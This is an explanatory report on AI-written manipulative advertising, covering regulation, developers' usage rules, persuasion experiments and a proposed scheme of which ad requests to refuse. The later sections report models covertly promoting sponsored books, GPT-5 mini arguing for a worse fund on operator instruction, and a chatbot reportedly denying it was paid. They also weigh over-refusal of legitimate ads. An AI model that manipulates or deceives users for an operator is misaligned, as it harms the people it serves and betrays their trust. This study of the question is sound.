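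In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. Its *Order to File a Special Report* covers advertising, safety and data handling. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the companies also had to describe their tests before and after launch and explain how they approve characters. The orders are for a study and include no finding of wrongdoing, but a similar order could require a company to disclose an ad system's instructions and sales targets.

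An authority can fill some of the gaps by testing a chatbot from outside, using invented conversations that differ only in whether the user is in debt. Suppose the chatbot shows the expensive loan in 30% of the conversations with signs of debt and in 20% of the others. The authority would need roughly 300 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would be cheap and would not require real users' messages. It could show that signs of debt affect the ads, but not whether anyone intended this. A system that relies on months of stored memories might also treat new test accounts quite differently from real users.

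### What ad archives record and omit

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable archive of their ads. Each ad must stay there for a year after it last appeared. The archive must record:

- the ad's content, including the product or brand
- who it was for, and who paid if that was someone else
- when it ran
- whether it was aimed at particular groups, and the main criteria used to include or exclude people
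- how many people it reached, with a breakdown by member state for the targeted groups.

An entry for the loan ad might therefore give the lender's name, the words "cash in your account tonight", one evening in November, "conversation context" as the targeting criterion and an audience of one. It would not have to include the model's instructions, the reward or the number of loans sold. It could not reproduce her messages about rent, because the archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ads. That restriction protects her, but it also removes the evidence of why the ad was objectionable. If the ad's wording revealed her situation, even publishing it could be a problem. A fuller record would have to be open only to regulators or approved researchers.

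Platforms have not always kept the required ad records. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X partly because its ad archive was slow to use and lacked the content of ads and the names of the companies paying for them. The same day, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show ads in its archive in full, as users see them, and to update the archive within 24 hours.

A complete archive would also include the AI-made variations of each ad, as Angus and colleagues want. If a mattress ad had 10,000 versions, an archive that stored only the advertiser's original text would omit nearly everything people saw. Storing every version would preserve the evidence, but investigators would need software to find the harmful ones.

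According to a study the European Commission published on 29 October 2026, more use of AI is likely to worsen the online advertising market's conflicts with EU law on privacy, safety and fairness. The study also found that advertisers lack the information they need to avoid funding fraud and illegal content, so even a careful lender may be unable to check where its ads go. It concluded that filling gaps in EU rules would improve transparency and user control.

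Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media, scanned 37,768 pictures and videos from Meta's archive in September 2026 and flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-made or manipulated. Only two of those came with ad text that mentioned AI, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). Resemble profits if advertisers and regulators worry about undisclosed AI, and it used its own product to classify the files. If that product wrongly flagged just 2% of the genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 flagged files, or a fifth, would be false alarms.

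The count is also a poor guide to how many ads broke the law. Fewer than half of the flagged files showed a person, and New York's law covers only synthetic performers. The EU's duty on advertisers applies to deepfakes, so a stylised drawing of a sofa needs no visible label. Resemble checked 971 files for provenance data, which records how a file was made, and found none in any of them. But it scanned them before 2 December 2026, the deadline for older AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

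Resemble also could not tell where most of the ads had run, because Meta removes US commercial ads from its public archive once they stop running. An American researcher who hears about a manipulative ad a week after it stops may find no trace of it.

### Central investigations and bigger fines

The Digital Fairness Act package would let the European Commission investigate some breaches of consumer law itself. National authorities now coordinate on cross-border cases, but each applies its own country's version of the directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation is that the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly.

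The Commission's new powers would cover "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current rules on cooperation, that means practices that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A manipulative ad feature that ran across ChatGPT's European markets could meet that test, but even serious harm by a lender that advertises in only one country could not.

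The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, each country's maximum fine would remain at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figure is available. Suppose a chatbot company has a turnover of €20 billion worldwide and €500 million in the countries affected. A national authority applying the 4% maximum could fine it up to €20 million, and the Commission up to €1.2 billion.

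The larger fine would matter most for companies that now find manipulation profitable even after a penalty. Central enforcement should also make testing easier, because one team could run the same conversations in many languages and compare the results. But the Commission would still need the platform's records to find out what the system optimised, and neither change would help if the company had not kept them.

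The proposed rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force. Until then, authorities can act against AI-written ads only under existing laws, and the country where the woman lives would probably remain responsible for dealing with the loan ad.

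## What AI developers forbid and what their models should refuse

Authorities usually investigate a manipulative ad after it has run, and they often lack the records to explain it. A language model's developer can act earlier, by training the model not to write the ad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have written rules relevant to manipulation. All except Anthropic also sell advertising.

### OpenAI's rules for its models and its ads

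OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A separate document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, followed by rules that only OpenAI can adjust, the operator's instructions and finally the user's. A model should do what an operator asks unless a higher rule forbids it. OpenAI gives operators "broad latitude", trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That may work for restrictions that users notice, but a shopper who can't tell that an assistant is slanting its comparisons has no reason to switch.

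The Model Spec also sets red lines for every use of the models, one of which rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and undermining human autonomy. A personalised advertising campaign is both targeted and scaled, so a manipulative one seems to cross this line. But the red line doesn't define manipulation. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a more specific top-level rule from an earlier version, which covers only the targeted manipulation of political views.

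The rule closest to commerce concerns hidden agendas. Under the February 2025 version, operators could give the AI a specialised role but could not make it pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. This would forbid the unlabelled mattress recommendation but allow an assistant to promote a mattress openly.

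On 29 October 2026, the day ChatGPT began adapting ads to conversations by default, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five core values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that pleads with shoppers not to leave weakens that ability. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are still defaults that operators and users can change.

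In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the red lines are unchanged and the ranking of instructions is fundamentally the same. He quotes a new passage that asks the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". That passage would favour telling the woman who can't pay her rent what a loan costs over six months. A labelled assistant that argues for one mattress is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases.

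OpenAI has separate principles for the ads it sells in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads will not influence answers, that they will always be separate and labelled, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that it will not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. During the first test, OpenAI kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from sensitive topics "like health, mental health or politics". Debt is not among those examples, so the loan ad might have appeared below a conversation about rent.

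These principles cover OpenAI's own product. An operator that builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model has not promised to keep the assistant's answers independent of advertisers.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. The condition on emotional appeals is close to Noggle's standard, by which an appeal to a feeling is acceptable if the feeling suits the facts. Operators can restrict what Claude does and give it a persona, but they can't make it work against its users, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

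The constitution's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. An ad that Claude drafts at someone's request is not Claude's own assertion, so whether Claude should write it depends mainly on the harm the ad might do. Any developer's rules would benefit from distinguishing between a model that talks to customers and one that drafts text for a seller.

Anthropic's usage policy covers the loan ad more directly than the other companies' rules. It forbids promoting short-term, high-interest lending that exploits vulnerable people. It also bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions, in wording similar to the EU AI Act's.

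Anthropic's promise not to advertise in Claude rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and unsolicited product placements, according to Qiu and Mei. The promise applies to Anthropic's own assistant, and other businesses can still build sales assistants on Anthropic's models. In the book-choice experiments, all five models, including one from Anthropic, promoted books covertly when told to.

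Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI focuses on deception. It forbids scams, deceptive impersonation and misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas. An ad in which an invented dentist recommends a toothpaste would probably break this policy, but a truthful loan ad aimed at someone in debt probably would not. Google's advertising business brings in $265 billion a year. As of January 2026, the company had kept ads out of its Gemini chatbot app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

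Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids fraud, impersonation and fake reviews. Because people can download these models and run them on their own computers, Meta has little chance of noticing a breach.

Meta's advertising standards forbid ads that state or imply that the advertiser knows certain personal attributes of the reader, including a vulnerable financial status. A lender could not open with "Behind on your rent?", but this rule on wording doesn't stop a system from choosing a reader because she is behind on her rent. The rule spares her an unsettling message, but it also removes a clue about why she is seeing the ad.

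| Developer | Rule most relevant to manipulative ads | Main limit on operators | Sells ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No manipulation, deception or exploitation of vulnerabilities | No posing as neutral while pushing an agenda | Yes |
| Anthropic | No manipulative techniques that impair decisions, and no predatory lending | No turning the model against its users | No |
| Google | No scams, deceptive impersonation or misleading claims of expertise | The same policy | Yes |
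| Meta | No fraud, impersonation or fake reviews | Licence terms, which Meta can rarely check | Yes |

Four companies are too few to show that companies write weaker rules on manipulation when they depend on advertising, especially since Google and Meta also regulate ads through separate advertising policies. OpenAI still has a conflict of interest, because it decides what counts as manipulation in ads that earn it money.

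### Manipulation as a large-scale risk

Some developers also treat manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

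The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The definition covers strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and it mentions personalised targeting and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

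Much of that definition could describe a manipulative ad system on a chatbot with a billion users. But the code addresses risks to society as a whole, so developers will naturally think first of elections and fraud, and are less likely to test for a system that makes a million shoppers overpay by €15 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

Neither document does much to help a model decide how to respond to a particular request. A model can be far below Google's threshold and still write a false deadline into a mattress retailer's ad.

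### What models do when told to persuade

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can Be a Dangerous Persuader*, tested whether models refuse unethical persuasion. Their framework, PersuSafety, covers six unethical topics and 15 unethical strategies. They ran eight widely used models through simulated conversations and checked whether each model rejected the task and, if it didn't, how it argued. The tasks with ethically neutral goals are the most relevant to advertising, because selling an ordinary product such as a mattress is also an ethically neutral goal.

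Most of the models had serious problems, such as failing to recognise harmful tasks and using unethical strategies. Meguellati and colleagues summarise the result as inconsistent refusal. Inconsistency is a particular weakness in advertising because advertisers can use software to repeat a request at almost no cost. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, an advertiser who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting the ad at least once.

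According to Greubel and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when a company's interests conflict with a user's, commercial incentives can lead models to favour more expensive sponsored products or to obscure the conflict. The fund-choice experiment showed similar behaviour. GPT-5 mini argued for the worse fund when told to, although it could almost always identify the better one without such instructions. It followed the operator's instructions against the user's interests, as we should expect when a model ranks operators' instructions above users' and no higher rule intervenes.

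*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues, reports studies on public policy, finance and health in which more than 10,000 people in the United States, the UK and India talked to an AI model. The model behaved manipulatively when prompted to, and it was able to change what participants believed and did. The results differed between subjects and between countries, so a developer can't assume that results from American users discussing politics will hold for British users choosing a loan.

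Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well they worked. Developers therefore can't treat rare use of these tactics as evidence that a model is harmless, or rare success as evidence that it behaves well. Decisions about refusal should depend more on the tactics than on their success, because advertising a false deadline is wrong even if nobody believes it.

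These experiments mostly tested models that had instructions or incentives to persuade, so they show what an operator can obtain but not how often operators ask for it. Newer models may also refuse more often. OpenAI has released tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec, but in October 2026 it acknowledged that its own models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

### Which requests a model should refuse

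Whether a model should refuse to write persuasive advertising has to depend on the request. Most advertising is harmless, so refusing all persuasion would protect hardly anyone and would make the model useless to advertisers. But a model that wrote whatever an advertiser wanted would produce false deadlines and disguised sales pitches that consumer law already forbids.

| Request | What the model should do | Main reason |
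|---|---|---|
| Write headlines for a running shoe | Write them | True claims leave readers free to decide |
| Adapt the tone for outgoing readers | Write it | Being outgoing is not a weakness |
| Announce a sale that really ends at midnight | Write it | The urgency matches the facts |
| Argue for a sponsored mattress under a clear label | Do it, without hiding facts that matter to the buyer | Shoppers know who is speaking, but omissions could still mislead them |
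| Present the same mattress as independent advice | Refuse | It hides the commercial intent |
| Invent a deadline, a customer or a dentist | Refuse | The claim is false |
| Say that the assistant will be hurt if a shopper leaves | Refuse | Nothing justifies the guilt |
| Pick out people in distress or with an addiction and sell to them | Refuse | It exploits a weakness |
| Deny being paid when a shopper asks | Refuse | A label doesn't correct the lie |

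Klenk's definition would make even the shoe ad manipulative if software chose its wording based on sales alone. That is a good reason to examine the software, but not for a model to refuse to write about group runs. Matching an ad's tone to a reader's trait becomes a problem when that trait is a fear or a compulsion. If a retailer wants copy for people who worry about their backs, the model can describe how well a mattress supports the spine, if the retailer has evidence for this. It shouldn't suggest that readers who buy a different mattress will end up needing surgery.

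The sponsored mattress is a harder case. In the book-choice experiments, most of the assistant's influence remained despite a warning and a label. That does not by itself justify a ban, because people who know they are talking to a salesperson may simply like what they hear, and a rule against enthusiasm would rule out most advertising. But much of the steering seemed to come from caveats and flat descriptions attached to the unlabelled books. The model should therefore also avoid hiding facts that matter to the buyer. The FTC's idea of materiality works here too, so a fact matters if it is likely to affect what she buys.

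The assistant should mention firmness for every firm mattress, including the sponsored one, and answer questions about price truthfully. It needn't volunteer that a shop across town is cheaper, since nobody expects that of a human salesperson. But if the same seller offers an identical mattress for less, the assistant shouldn't recommend the expensive one. By the same standard, GPT-5 mini should have refused to promote the worse fund. This standard may be stricter than the law, because a court could rule slanted but accurate descriptions legal. Developers can reasonably ask for more than a court would, because a seller loses much less from a refusal than from a fine.

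Posing as impartial is different from writing enthusiastic copy. "The best mattress you'll ever own" is ordinary exaggeration on a poster, because everyone knows the seller is speaking. But when an assistant tells someone that it has compared the options and would choose this mattress for them, they take it as a judgement about their needs. The model should refuse to say this if it would say the same of any mattress whose maker had paid.

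The rule against inventing people allows fictional characters that nobody would mistake for real customers, such as a talking badger in a mattress advertisement. It excludes characters like Henry the bootmaker, because shoppers could believe that a real craftsman was closing his workshop. When a retailer asks for a testimonial, the model can edit a real customer's comments or leave blanks for the retailer to fill in.

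The rule on distress needs more judgement than the others. A debt charity that wants to reach people behind on their rent is trying to help them, and a credit union may be offering them a better loan than they have. A model should help both. It should refuse when a seller targets these people because their distress makes them likely to accept poor terms, or when a betting company asks it to find customers who chase their losses late at night. If the model can't tell which case applies, it can ask about the interest rate. Of all the refusals in the table, this one goes furthest beyond what authorities have punished, but the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities and the advertising industry's own code both support it.

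An operator may have good reasons to keep its instructions and commission rates confidential, so the model can decline to give details. But it must not deny that someone is paying, which the chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment reportedly did.

### Objections to refusal

A model is often given only one request from a campaign. Someone who asks for ten friendly headlines about a short-term loan may work for a credit union, or for a lender that plans to show the headlines to people facing eviction. When an operator uses a model through its own software, the model can't determine whether anyone else will read the output, as OpenAI acknowledges. An advertiser can also divide the work, using one model to list the signs of desperation and another to write the copy.

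This is a serious objection to relying on refusal for copywriting, and it is one reason to let models write most ads. The objection is much weaker for a sales assistant, which sees the operator's instructions and everything the shopper has written. Dividing the work is also harder if one AI agent runs the whole campaign. Mowshowitz notes that under OpenAI's new Model Spec, the model must not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. That rule would not help if the advertiser gave each part of the work to a different company's model.

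Another objection is that refusals block legitimate work. Suppose a model receives a million advertising requests, of which 1% are manipulative. If it refuses 90% of the manipulative requests and 5% of the others, it stops 9,000 manipulative ads and 49,500 legitimate ones. Novelists may also need a swindler's sales pitch, and the book-choice experiments required assistants that concealed their persuasion.

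A model can reduce these mistakes by responding to what the request contains rather than to suspicions about the person making it. It can also refuse only part of a task. If it is asked for a mattress ad with an invented deadline, it can leave out the deadline, write the rest of the ad, and ask when the sale really ends, which a retailer with a real sale can answer in a few seconds.

Advertisers who dislike the rules can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain. They don't need the most capable model, since the much older GPT-3.5 matched human copywriters in Meguellati and colleagues' first study. Refusal will do little to stop a determined fraudster, who will probably switch.

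Many manipulative ads may come from businesses that don't intend to manipulate anyone. If the writing tool built into an advertising platform doesn't add a false deadline that a retailer never asked for, the retailer is unlikely to install its own model to get one. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues more generally that developers should want their own models not to cause harm, whatever models other people release. Advertisers also still need platforms to show their ads, and those platforms can reject an ad whichever model wrote it.

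The objection about private power is harder to answer. If a few companies' models write most advertising, their refusals become rules about what businesses can say, without a legislature having voted on them. The objection is weak against refusals to write false claims, because legislatures have already banned such claims and the US Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is stronger against the rule on distress, which could stop an American lender from running an ad that no US authority has forbidden.

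Developers can limit this power by publishing their rules, keeping refusals narrow and telling the advertiser what the model has refused to write. According to Constantin, OpenAI is asking the public what they disagree with in its new Model Spec. Consultation is useful, but the company still makes the decision and earns money from ads, so somebody else should set the rules that protect people from its own advertising.

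A model that can talk to millions of customers at once should not copy salespeople's bad behaviour, although sellers might add that this would hold models to a stricter standard than people. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which insurance agents working on commission recommended products that were strictly worse for their customers. This is a reason to improve the agents' behaviour.

### Alternatives to refusal

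Contract terms can cover conduct that the model has no information about. For example, a developer can forbid a lender to use signs of debt to choose who sees its ads, whatever their wording, and can close the lender's account if it breaks the rule. Such a rule doesn't block any honest requests. However, the developer has to discover the breach, and it loses a paying customer when it closes the account.

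Logging makes such breaches easier to discover, but it can prevent them only if someone reads the logs. The platform is in the best position to keep them, because advertisers see so little. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. This protects users' privacy, but it prevents a careful lender from checking whether its ads are reaching mainly people in financial trouble. Logs also create a privacy risk, since they may contain conversations about debts and illnesses. To limit that risk, a platform could keep complete records of instructions and sales targets but store only a small sample of conversations, for a short time.

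Limiting what the system optimises for would address one cause of manipulation. Suppose a careful model puts a false deadline in one headline in 1,000. A retailer that generates 10,000 headlines gets about ten false ones. If those sell best, software that optimises for sales will show them to more and more people. A model that refused more reliably would write fewer false headlines, but might still write some. The platform could check every headline before testing it, count refunds and complaints against an ad, and keep signs of distress out of the data the system learns from.

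OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT is a limit of this kind, and it removes one reason for a chatbot to discourage users from ending a conversation. But the promise doesn't cover purchases, which OpenAI's advertising system can optimise for.

Keeping ads separate from a chatbot's answers protects the part people trust most. Qiu and Mei describe four levels of commercial influence, from shallowest to deepest: mentioning a product, framing a subject, redirecting what the user does next and shaping long-term preferences. Labels work badly at the deeper levels, but full separation prevents payment from influencing the answer. Separation would not stop a company from favouring its own products, which Qiu and Mei treat as a matter for antitrust law.

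Users also have to trust that OpenAI keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions on accounts with and without ads and check whether advertisers' products appear more often in the answers on the accounts with ads. It would be fairer to compare free accounts with each other, since paid plans may use different models. This is possible because OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

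Separating ads from answers doesn't improve the ads themselves. The loan ad can sit below the answer, clearly labelled, and still be shown to a woman because she can't pay her rent. Limiting the signals the system may use to target ads would help more here than a refusal, because the main problem is who sees the ad, and the model that wrote it may have no information about that.
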